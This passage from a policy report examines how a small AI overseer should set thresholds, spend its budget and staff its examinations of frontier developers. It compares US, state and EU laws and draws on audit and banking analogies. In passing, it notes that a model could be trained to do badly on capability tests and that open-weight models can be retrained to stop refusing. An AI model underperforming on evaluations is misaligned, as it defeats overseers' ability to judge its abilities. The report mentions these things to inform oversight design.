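| DeepSeek | Unclear | No public accounts | Unknown |

Five developers are therefore almost certain to be in the top tier. Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba, Nvidia and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could join them. Nvidia and ByteDance were both training models with more than 10^25 operations by 2025. Deep oversight would cost $5.34 million a year per developer, or about $27 million a year for five developers and $53 million for ten.

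The middle tier may be nearly empty. A developer would be in it only if it had trained a frontier model and passed both tests for the large tier, but had spent less than $10 billion or earned no more than $5 billion. That might describe Mistral and a few well-funded startups. A company as big as Amazon would go from no duties to the heaviest ones with a single training run. The cheaper compliance audit would therefore rarely be the only check on a company, and a budget would be too low if it assumed that many developers needed only the audit.

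Chinese developers are also hard to place in a tier. The bill covers models available to American users, which would include DeepSeek's, but in practice a private company in Hangzhou doesn't have to show the Commerce Department its accounts or computing logs, so the department might have to guess the company's tier without them.

### State laws and the EU

California, New York and Illinois use the same 10^26 threshold with a simpler size test. California's SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption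 Debate* (2025). The legislature then replaced that test with California's revenue figure, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). SB 315 is the only one of the three laws to require yearly independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

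The EU's AI Act sets a much lower line, 10^25 operations, and has no revenue or spending test. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the line, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The company can argue that its model doesn't pose a "systemic risk" despite reaching the line. The Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities, and lists autonomy and tool use among the factors that can be decisive.

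| Law | Status | Computation line | Size test | Outside check required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee in September 2026 | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Yearly audit for large; IVO as well for very large |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue last year | None |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue last year | None |
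| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 1, 2027 | 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue last year | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Commission enforcing since August 2026 | 10^25 | None | Commission may test models itself |

None of these laws depends on where a developer has its headquarters. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the New York State Senate, exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research.

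The federal bill would change who gets audited, because it would stop states from imposing their own auditing and transparency duties for catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. A company that has trained a frontier model, earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI in three years would need a yearly audit under Illinois law from 2028, but not under the federal bill. A laboratory with $20 million of yearly revenue and $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need a federal audit but no state one. The laboratory is probably more useful to audit, so the federal test seems better at this level of spending.

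The state laws and the federal bill also differ in how soon a developer qualifies. A startup that began selling a model in January 2027 and earned $2 billion that year would not count as large under the state laws until January 2028, but it could qualify under the federal bill within a month or two.

### How many models cross each line

A fixed computation threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many. They projected that the total computing power available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 40 percent of it would go to training released models, falling to 30 percent from 2027. They divided that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions.

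The table shows their median forecasts. The first three rows count all models released by the end of each year. The last row counts only models released that year whose training runs are within a factor of ten of the largest to date.

| Line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10^26 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Above 10^27 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 |
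| Within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The ranges are wide. For 10^26, Kumar and Manning's 90 percent interval runs from 12 to 38 models by the end of 2026 and from 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. They also tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and the true counts fell within their intervals every time, but this is a weak test because they had used data from those years to set up the model.

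Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar figures by a somewhat different method. It forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in a cautious scenario, 80 in an aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. It counted a model and its later retrained versions as one.

So far, the known number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations is well below the median forecasts. In the summer of 2026, Crowell & Moring still described it as a handful. As of July, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, barely more than Grok-3 used in early 2025. Epoch AI had found that the computation used to train the largest language models was growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 4.5 × 10^27 operations by July 2026.

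There are two likely explanations. First, developers have largely stopped publishing these figures, so many models above the line may be missing from the count. Second, some developers changed how they train. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training. The forecasts may still be right about the true total, but nobody outside the companies can check.

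There are also fewer developers than models. Epoch AI's list has 33 models above 10^25 operations from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of those models. At the same ratio, 24 models above 10^26 would come from about nine developers. The 81 models forecast for 2028 would come from about 29, but 29 is probably too high because the leading companies will keep adding models.

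The number of developers affects the budget more than the number of releases does. At standard depth, each developer costs about $1.05 million a year plus $100,000 per release. Overseeing 24 releases in a year would cost about $11.9 million if they came from nine developers and $27.6 million if they came from 24.

### Computation, revenue, spending and capability

An advantage of a computation threshold is that developers know early whether they will cross it. They plan large training runs months ahead, so the threshold can trigger duties before the model exists. Revenue comes after release, and testers can't measure a model's abilities until it exists.

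Training computation is easy for a developer to record and hard for an outsider to verify. When Epoch AI used test scores to estimate computation for models whose true figures it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put GPT-4.5 (estimated at 6.4 × 10^25) above the American line and Claude Opus 4 below it. An overseer therefore needs access to the developer's records to enforce a computation line.

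A developer could stay under the threshold without building a weaker model by using a large model to write training material for a smaller one. The American laws count the computation used for the original training and later modifications but don't mention the computation used to produce the data. Experiments don't count either. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though its final training run was smaller.

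A fixed computation line goes out of date in two opposite ways. As chips get cheaper, more companies can cross it. On H100 chips, Nvidia's leading product in 2023, a run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $210 million at $3 per chip-hour, if the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed. A chip that did three times as much work per dollar would cut that to $70 million. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they allow a dangerous model to stay below the line. The FRONTIER Act's regulator could raise the line in response to cheaper chips but could not lower it in response to better algorithms. Kumar and Manning note that the EU can move its line in either direction.

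The FRONTIER Act's review of thresholds every two years may also be too slow. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of models above 10^26 more than triples between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. A threshold that moves with the largest training run would keep the workload steadier, at 14 to 16 new models a year. But the size of the largest run is usually a trade secret, so the regulator would have to collect the figures in confidence and publish a new threshold every few months.

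Revenue is the easiest criterion to check, at least for companies with audited accounts, and a company would struggle to understate it for long. But it has little to do with danger. Aramco, the Saudi oil company, has enough revenue to pass any of these tests and trained a model with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, but it is hardly a leading AI developer.

Spending tracks a company's effort more closely than computation does, and it includes experiments that a computation threshold misses. But it is harder to audit, because the same chips may both train models and serve customers, and the company decides how to split the cost. The bill counts money whether a company records it as an expense or as an investment, so companies can't avoid the threshold by relabeling spending, but they still decide how to split the cost of shared chips. Outsiders rarely see any figures for private companies. Epoch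 AI could compare the research spending of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai with the cost of their final training runs only because both had published documents to sell shares in Hong Kong.

Requiring developers to meet both a revenue test and a spending test leaves a gap. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, supports the bill but points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it sells anything, and would then fall outside the top tier. He would apply the tier to any frontier developer that passes either test, but that would also cover companies like Aramco if they ever trained one model above the frontier threshold. A test based on spending alone seems better, because it would cover the research company and leave out the oil company.

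Overseers care about what a model can do. Testing whether a model can break into a hardened network would identify a dangerous model from a small, efficient developer even if it met none of the other criteria. King wants strong results on official benchmarks to count as an alternative to the computation threshold. But test scores have serious problems as a legal trigger. Someone has to keep building harder tests, as UK AISI must now do to replace Zero Energy. A developer could also keep a model's score down by making little effort to draw out its abilities or by training it to do badly.

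A small agency could sensibly use computation to decide which developers must report, spending to decide which ones to examine closely, and capability tests to add developers that the first two measures miss. The EU's power to designate models is already a version of the third part. The FRONTIER Act has only the first two.

### Regulate the company or the model

Under the EU's rules, a provider has duties for each model above the threshold. The American laws cover a company if it trains a model with enough computation, and the company's size then determines how much it has to do.

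The argument for focusing on the company is that many of an overseer's concerns, such as stolen weights or managers ignoring warnings, depend on the company's security and governance rather than on any one model. Rules about released products also miss models that a company uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act would have IVOs examine those models.

Companies are also easier to count and track than models. Developers now update their models so often that it is unclear when one model ends and the next begins, and each law has to define a "substantial" change. If GPT-5 had fallen below a computation threshold and GPT-4.5 above it, a rule based only on models would have covered the older, weaker one. King also worries that the model may stop being the right thing to regulate, because customers adapt models and connect them to other software after release.

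The argument for focusing on the model is that the dangerous ability is in the model. Most of Amazon's and Microsoft's AI products have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Rules triggered by a company's size can impose duties on harmless products and miss a small company with a dangerous product.

Rules can also cover models, which may be used outside the company that made them. A rule about DeepSeek itself would be almost unenforceable outside China, but an American or British overseer could examine its published models. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a particular model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and by default the order would also apply to modified versions of it.

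Published weights also complicate model rules. Under the American definitions, a model's computation includes both its original training run and later changes. On a strict reading, someone who fine-tuned a downloaded model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations might count as a frontier developer, even if the fine-tuning cost a few thousand dollars. Kumar and Manning expect a similar question in the EU, where rules might reach companies that modify someone else's model. An overseer could have to cover hundreds of extra developers, each required to report on its new model.

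The company seems a better unit than the model for deciding where to send examiners. About two-thirds of the cost of standard oversight stays the same however many models a developer releases, and an overseer can apply what it learns about a company to that company's next model. The model is the better unit for deciding what to test and when to intervene, and the only practical one for developers that refuse to cooperate.

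## Judge what is missed when only the largest are covered

Examiners start with the largest developers when thresholds are based on computation, revenue or spending. Whether that is a good use of a small budget depends on how much danger the other developers pose and whether an overseer could find it cheaply.

### The case for starting with the largest

New and dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the largest developers' models. Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in nearly every major operating system and web browser and wrote working attacks for them, some for less than $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index compares companies' safety practices, and the institute is a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. An overseer that had never examined Anthropic would have had to wait for the company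 to disclose these abilities.

Spending and users are concentrated too. OpenAI's research computing costs many times what Mistral probably spends on AI in a year, and three companies made most of the models on Epoch AI's list of the largest training runs. OpenAI, Google and Meta each reported hundreds of millions of users for their AI assistants in 2025, so a fault in one of them reaches far more people than a fault in a startup's product.

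Caputo also gives a practical reason. Large training runs need scarce chips and electricity, which regulators can track, and large companies can best bear the cost of regulation. An overseer that can afford only four or five deep examinations should probably spend most of its money on the leading developers, but covering only the largest would miss several kinds of risk.

### Models that anyone can download

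The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading closed models by months. An open-weight model may be able to do by next autumn what a leading model can do this winter. The safeguards on the leading model don't help at that point, because users can retrain the open-weight model to stop refusing requests, and its developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

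Examining the leaders still helps here, because it shows what is coming. If testers find that a closed model can break into hospital networks, hospitals have until open-weight models catch up to fix their systems. But the overseer won't know when that happens unless it also tests open-weight models as they come out. Testing them is fairly cheap, since it needs nobody's permission and the overseer has already built the tests. Twenty tests of the size priced earlier would cost about $46,000 per model at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, and probably less on a cheaper model.

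### Foreign developers

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, whose internal records an American or British overseer can't read. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had not published safety frameworks, and its reviewers thought the three companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own efforts.

More money would buy more tests of these models, but the tests wouldn't show how well the companies protect unreleased models or what they do when a test goes badly. Oversight of DeepSeek from Washington would therefore be much shallower than oversight of OpenAI, whatever the budget.

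### Specialised biological models

Some models work on DNA or proteins rather than ordinary language, and they need far less computation. ESM3, a protein-design model that the startup EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a hundredth of the American threshold of 10^26. The FRONTIER Act covers only general-purpose models above that threshold, so it would miss ESM3 on both counts.

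President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Since then, American oversight of these models has depended largely on their developers' caution. The Arc Institute, a non-profit that built a DNA model called Evo 2, left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data, but other developers could choose to include them.

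It would be difficult to stretch an existing budget to cover biological models. They produce sequences instead of answers, so the tests built for chatbots and agents mostly don't work on them. An overseer would need biologists and perhaps some laboratory work. Two biologists would cost about $700,000 a year at the rates used earlier, not counting experiments. But few organizations build the most capable biological models, so a small team could probably keep track of them.

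### Does size predict care?

An overseer could safely skip the smaller developers if they were at least as careful as the large ones. The AI Safety Index offers some evidence on whether they are. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as testing for dangerous abilities, whistleblower protection and the quality of the safety framework. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table also shows each company's probable tier under the FRONTIER Act.

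| Developer | Score | Grade | Answered the institute's survey | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Very large |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | Very large |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Very large |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Very large |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes | Unknown |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No | Very large, or none |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No | Very large |
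| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | Unknown |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | None, or large |

The five companies almost certainly in the top tier average 1.78 and the other four average 0.64, so the companies that a size rule might leave out do look less careful. But size is a poor guide to any one company. Meta and Alibaba earn far more than Anthropic and score much lower. xAI has SpaceX's money behind it, but the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. The five top-tier scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, a wider gap than the one between the two averages.

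The index partly measures how much companies disclose. The four companies that didn't answer the survey have the four lowest scores, and answering it is one of the indicators. Ten of the 37 indicators concern what a company shares with the public, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. The index also covers no small startups, and the smallest developer in it is well funded.

Even so, the scores are a reason to worry about the second tier of developers, and they change quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) described a clear divide between the top three and everyone else. Seven months later the top three were the same, but Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. An overseer that used the December scores to choose which companies to skip in 2026 might have skipped xAI just as its ranking was falling.

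### New entrants, and what audit inspectors found

A company can also become important between reviews. xAI was founded in 2023 and had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations by early 2025. An overseer that reviewed its list of developers every three years might not have done a review in that time.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and the rest at least once every three years. Inspectors check some of each firm's audits and count an audit as deficient if the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. The table gives the share of inspected audits that were deficient, from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Some of the 2024 figures are estimates.

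| Group of firms | Visits | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | Yearly | 26% | 20% |
| Big Four plus BDO and Grant Thornton | Yearly | 34% | 26% |
| Eight other large American firms, outside the global networks | Yearly | 53% | 52% |
| Foreign members of global networks | Every three years | 35% | 26% |
| Smaller firms outside the global networks | Every three years | 67% | 61% |

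In 2024, the smallest audit firms, which are inspected least often, had three times the deficiency rate of the Big Four. Inspection frequency doesn't seem to explain the difference, so it may not be a warning against overseeing only the largest. Foreign members of global networks are inspected only every three years and had the same deficiency rate as the six big American network firms. The eight other American firms are inspected every year and had twice that rate. Belonging to a network probably matters more, since it gives a firm shared methods, training and specialists to consult.

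If AI developers are similar, an overseer choosing among the smaller ones should ask whether they have experienced safety staff and tested methods. It could learn a good deal about this from job listings, published research and a few interviews.

These rates are limited evidence. The PCAOB warns that its inspection reports are not overall ratings, and inspectors choose many audits because they look risky. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a correction of the accounts. This is a fair point, though the center represents auditors and so has reason to stress it.

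The newest figures are harder to trust. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report that the Big Four's deficiency rate fell to 8 percent in the 2025 inspections, while BDO and Grant Thornton were at 34 and 33 percent. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 percent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. The post suggests that the largest firms persuaded the board or the SEC to drop some findings, but describes this as speculation. If so, the gap between the Big Four and the others is partly due to the Big Four's greater influence over their regulators. An AI overseer that depends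 on a few powerful companies for access could have the same problem.

BF Borgers, a small Colorado accounting firm, more than doubled its clients between 2019 and 2021 without adding staff, and one person was responsible for 147 audits, according to Fortune (2024). Inspectors found 8 of 9 audits deficient in 2019 and 11 of 11 in both 2021 and 2022, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Permanently Bans BF Borgers and Its Owner Benjamin Borgers*. The SEC shut the firm down in 2024, finding that 369 clients had used its work in public filings and that at least 75 percent of those filings relied on audits that broke the rules.

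The PCAOB noticed BF Borgers because it sorts audit firms by number of clients. More than 80 percent of the firm's clients were too small for the large stock exchanges, so a rule based on the value of the companies audited would have put it near the bottom of the list. Even so, the firm kept working for about five years after its bad result in 2019. Adding a careless small developer to the list might achieve even less if the overseer has no legal powers.

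The PCAOB spends part of its budget on inspecting smaller firms. The Big Four audit about 80 percent of the stock market by value, but they, BDO and Grant Thornton together performed only 312 of the roughly 800 audits that inspectors reviewed in 2024. Smaller firms performed the rest, about three-fifths.

That split makes sense for auditors, but an AI overseer shouldn't simply copy it. The PCAOB can demand files and reviews hundreds of audits a year, so it can estimate how often each group fails. There are only ten to fifteen frontier developers, and there is no agreed definition of a deficient one. Size is also a reasonable guide to the harm from a bad audit, because a small firm's bad audits mainly hurt investors in its small clients. It is a worse guide for AI, because a small developer can publish a dangerous model to the whole world.

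### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors also sort by size. In July 2018, after Congress loosened the rules for mid-sized banks, the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion of assets to $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

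Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review, which reached four conclusions. The bank's board and managers failed to manage its risks. Supervisors didn't fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When they found problems, they didn't make the bank fix them quickly enough. The loosened rules and a less assertive approach to supervision made their work harder.

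In its review, the Federal Reserve estimated that raising the threshold had delayed closer supervision of this bank by at least three years. Supervisors spent fewer hours on the bank from 2017 to 2019 even as it grew. They also hesitated to prepare it early for the stricter rules, because senior officials didn't want them to apply those rules below the threshold. The new team was to have 20 people instead of about eight, but it was formed only after the bank crossed the threshold in February 2021, which staff called a "cliff effect".

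The old ratings also delayed the new team. By autumn 2021 it was considering a poor rating for the bank's governance, but colleagues thought it was too soon after the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory. The downgrade came in August 2022. According to the Federal Reserve, supervisors then spent more than seven months drafting an informal enforcement agreement to fix the problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

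Not everyone accepts the fourth conclusion. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the Federal Reserve's inspector general blamed the loosened rules only for the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. In its *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, the Federal Reserve gave as one reason for a second review that its own staff had done the first quickly and with a limited scope. The consulting firm Starling did the new review and found that the 2018 changes had not caused the delays, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). Starling blamed a culture in which staff felt safer not acting until they were certain.

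Senators had already questioned Starling's independence in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), because of its ties to Randal Quarles, the official who had overseen the loosening. The Federal Reserve hasn't released the full report, so outsiders can't check the finding. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Starling's review dates the main warning signs to March 2022, a year after the bank had crossed the line, while the inspector general and the first review both found that the higher threshold had weakened supervision before that. The earlier weakening is what matters for coverage. Even the first review, quoted in RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), said that stricter rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

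The change in oversight at the threshold would probably be more abrupt for AI. The bank had about eight supervisors before it crossed its threshold, whereas a developer below a frontier threshold might have none. Banks also report their assets regularly, so supervisors could see this one approaching the threshold, but an overseer may not hear about a training run until it is over.

The comparison is weak in other ways. The bank had 31 unresolved warnings when it failed, three times as many as similar banks. Its supervisors' main difficulty was acting on the problems they had found, and covering more companies wouldn't solve that. They could also order the bank to change, whereas the American and British AI institutes can't order a developer to do so.

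### Do heavy duties protect the largest companies?

Critics of the FRONTIER Act have the opposite worry, that strict duties could help the largest developers by keeping challengers out. Amuse on X, a conservative opinion newsletter, argues that compliance is a fixed cost, and that a company with $5 billion of revenue can wait months for an assessor and pay staff to do the paperwork, but a laboratory of 12 engineers can't. If only a few firms hold licences to assess developers, long waits for an appointment could keep some developers from competing. The newsletter also notes that OpenAI's lobbyists support some of the bill's provisions.

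The bill's tiers partly address this, as the newsletter acknowledges. A developer in the large tier must have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year. A level-one audit at Brundage and colleagues' higher price of $600,000 would cost about 0.18 percent of that. A developer that just reaches the top tier spends about $3.3 billion a year, and deep oversight at $5.34 million would cost 0.16 percent of that. Oversight would therefore take a similarly small share of spending in both tiers. The developer's own compliance staff would cost extra, but even if they cost ten times as much as the audit, the total would stay around 2 percent.

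Delay is the more serious part of the objection. A startup that waits nine months for an assessor could run out of money, and tiers don't protect a company that has just crossed into a higher one. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report on the assessor market every year. The newsletter reasonably calls for more, including published waiting times, written reasons for rejections, and a right to take completed work from one assessor to another.

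OpenAI's support for covering only the largest developers is weak evidence either way. According to Amuse on X, the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wants federal rules to concentrate on the few well-funded companies that build the most advanced AI. Such rules would burden OpenAI itself, though it could presumably afford them easily.

The objection does matter for anyone who wants to fill the gaps described above. Auditing every small developer would catch more careless companies, but it would also create the barrier the critics fear. An overseer should therefore prefer checks that take little of a small developer's time and money.

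### What a tight budget can do about the gaps

Testing every important model as it comes out is the cheapest remedy. Suppose ten smaller developers each release three models a year. Running twenty tests on each of the 30 models would cost about $1.4 million, and three staff would cost another $1.05 million. The total, roughly $2.4 million, is less than half the price of one deep examination.

Screening of this kind makes mistakes. Suppose, with invented rates, that three of the 30 models are dangerous, and that the tests catch 80 percent of the dangerous models but also flag 10 percent of the others. The overseer would flag about five models a year. On average, 2.4 of those would be dangerous, and another 0.6 dangerous models would be missed. Twenty days of closer testing on each flagged model would take 100 working days a year, which three people could easily fit in. But they would still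 miss about three dangerous models every five years, and they would learn nothing about how well any of the companies protect their weights.

Random selection can find problems that screening misses. A standard examination of a developer with three releases a year costs about $1.35 million. If the overseer examined one of the ten smaller developers at random each year, each would have a 10 percent chance of being examined in any year and a 27 percent chance over three years. Examining all ten every three years, as the PCAOB would, costs about $4.5 million a year, and a developer could relax for a while after its examination. Random selection costs less and keeps some pressure on developers that have just been examined.

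Random visits deter developers only if the penalty is large enough. If a company saves $2 million by skipping safety tests and has a one in ten chance of being examined, only a penalty of more than $20 million would deter it, even if examiners always found out. California's law allows up to $1 million per violation. Random visits also need a legal right of entry, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI has.

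An overseer can instead examine a developer only after a trigger, such as a serious incident. This sends examiners where a problem is known to exist, and the Hugging Face investigation suggests that an examination would cost about $500,000. But the examination comes after the harm, and this approach works badly for open-weight models because a developer may never learn what someone did with a copy of its model.

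Fast growth would be an earlier trigger. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in two years, or grew about 73 percent a year, which would have stood out among banks. That rate wouldn't stand out among AI developers, since the computation used for the largest language models had been growing about fivefold a year. The trigger would have to pick out developers growing faster than the leaders. The departure of several senior safety staff at once might be another good trigger, and it costs almost nothing to watch for.

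Subsidised evaluations would suit developers that can't afford a proper audit, such as university groups and the makers of biological models. Ten level-one audits a year would cost $3 million to $6 million at Brundage and colleagues' prices. But careful developers are the most likely to apply. The overseer could partly offset this by offering the money first to developers it had flagged in screening, in return for access to their next model before release.

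IFP's $17.8 million for examinations would pay for three deep examinations, with $1.8 million left over. Paying for only two would leave about $7.1 million, which could fund a mix of these checks.

| Check on smaller developers | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Screening of 30 releases, with closer tests of those flagged | $2.4 million |
| Two standard examinations, one random and one triggered | $2.7 million |
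| Reserve for one incident investigation | $0.5 million |
| Three subsidised level-one audits | $1.4 million |
| Total | $7.0 million |

Whether to make that trade depends on which large developer loses its deep examination. Losing Anthropic's would probably be tolerable, because METR has studied the company for much of 2026 and UK AISI also tests it. If the developer were xAI, which has a failing grade and has had much less outside scrutiny, the overseer would do better to keep the third examination and spend its last $1.8 million on screening.

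## Check whether staff, access or deadlines are the tighter limit

The calculations so far assume that an overseer with enough money can hire the staff, get access to the models and finish the work in time. If it can't do one of these, a bigger budget won't let it cover more developers. The number it can cover is the smallest of four numbers: how many developers it can afford to examine, how many it has the staff for, how many give it access, and how many it can review before they release their models.

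Suppose an agency has $100 million, which at IFP's rates pays for nine teams of eight examiners. It has filled 40 of the 72 posts, and six developers cooperate. Its current staff can cover five developers. Another $10 million wouldn't raise that number, because the agency already has about $14.6 million that it can't spend for lack of staff. Filling the other 32 posts would raise coverage only to six, because no other developers cooperate.

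### Staff

The median software engineer at the AI companies Mahmood examined earns over $500,000, more than two and a half times the $195,200 salary in the estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP). The usual federal pay rules don't let an agency close that gap, however large its budget. IFP notes that NIST can pay senior researchers more than the ordinary scale allows, through special posts for scientists or appointments outside the normal hiring system. Even that pay falls far short of $500,000.

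Faster hiring is easier to arrange than higher pay. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal rules, would give CAISI hiring powers like those of the CHIPS program, which subsidizes American chip factories. Khan (2026), in a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, replies that these powers would speed up hiring without closing the pay gap. Khan thinks an evaluator with about $100 million a year would have more trouble paying for scarce experts and classified computing than for ordinary computing.

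CAISI already has some freedom to hire quickly. Its 2026 vacancy notice for an evaluator, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, uses direct-hire authority, which lets managers skip the usual ranking of applicants. The job requires relevant experience but not a degree. The notice cites a "severe shortage of candidates", but that is a standard legal ground for direct hiring, so it is only weak evidence of how hard this post was to fill.

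The terms of employment may put off more people than the paperwork does. A new employee may have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest. The employee also has to pass a drug test and file a financial disclosure every year. Someone leaving an AI company would take a large pay cut for a job that might end after a year.

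Some very good people take these jobs anyway. Transformer reports that CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. In London, the leader of UK AISI's red team (which attacks models to find their weaknesses) chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The institute's employees came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. A small agency can probably fill its posts with people who care more about the work than the salary. It is much less clear that the United States could find 184 such people, the number in IFP's full version.

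Each departure also hurts a small agency more. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported departures from CAISI, which lacks a permanent leader, but gave no number. If the center has about thirty people, which would fit both its budget and the comparison with Britain, three resignations would remove a tenth of its staff.

Khan argues that an evaluator can hardly avoid hiring from the AI companies, because the expertise barely exists elsewhere, and that it therefore needs rules on conflicts of interest. But if those rules keep two members of a team of eight off any work on OpenAI, their former employer, the team has only six people for that work and loses the two who know the company best.

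Other overseers will soon need the same people. On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a White House accord promising to use independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Khan says that a pool of qualified auditors doesn't meaningfully exist yet. Until it does, an overseer that gets extra money may mostly use it to hire staff away from another.

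### Access

CAISI's voluntary agreements give it quite good access to models. Under those it signed in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it can test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. In its announcement, CAISI mentions no right to read internal records or interview staff, which an auditor would need.

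A developer that refuses to give the UK institute access to its models breaks no law. In 2024, a committee of British MPs reported that the institute could not test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to such tests at a summit the previous November. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the committee wanted the next government to name the companies that refused. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Refusing access may therefore not even harm a company's reputation.

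An evaluator without early access can usually test the public version later, but not if the developer restricts the release. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on September 1, 2026, and did not let UK AISI test it beforehand. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

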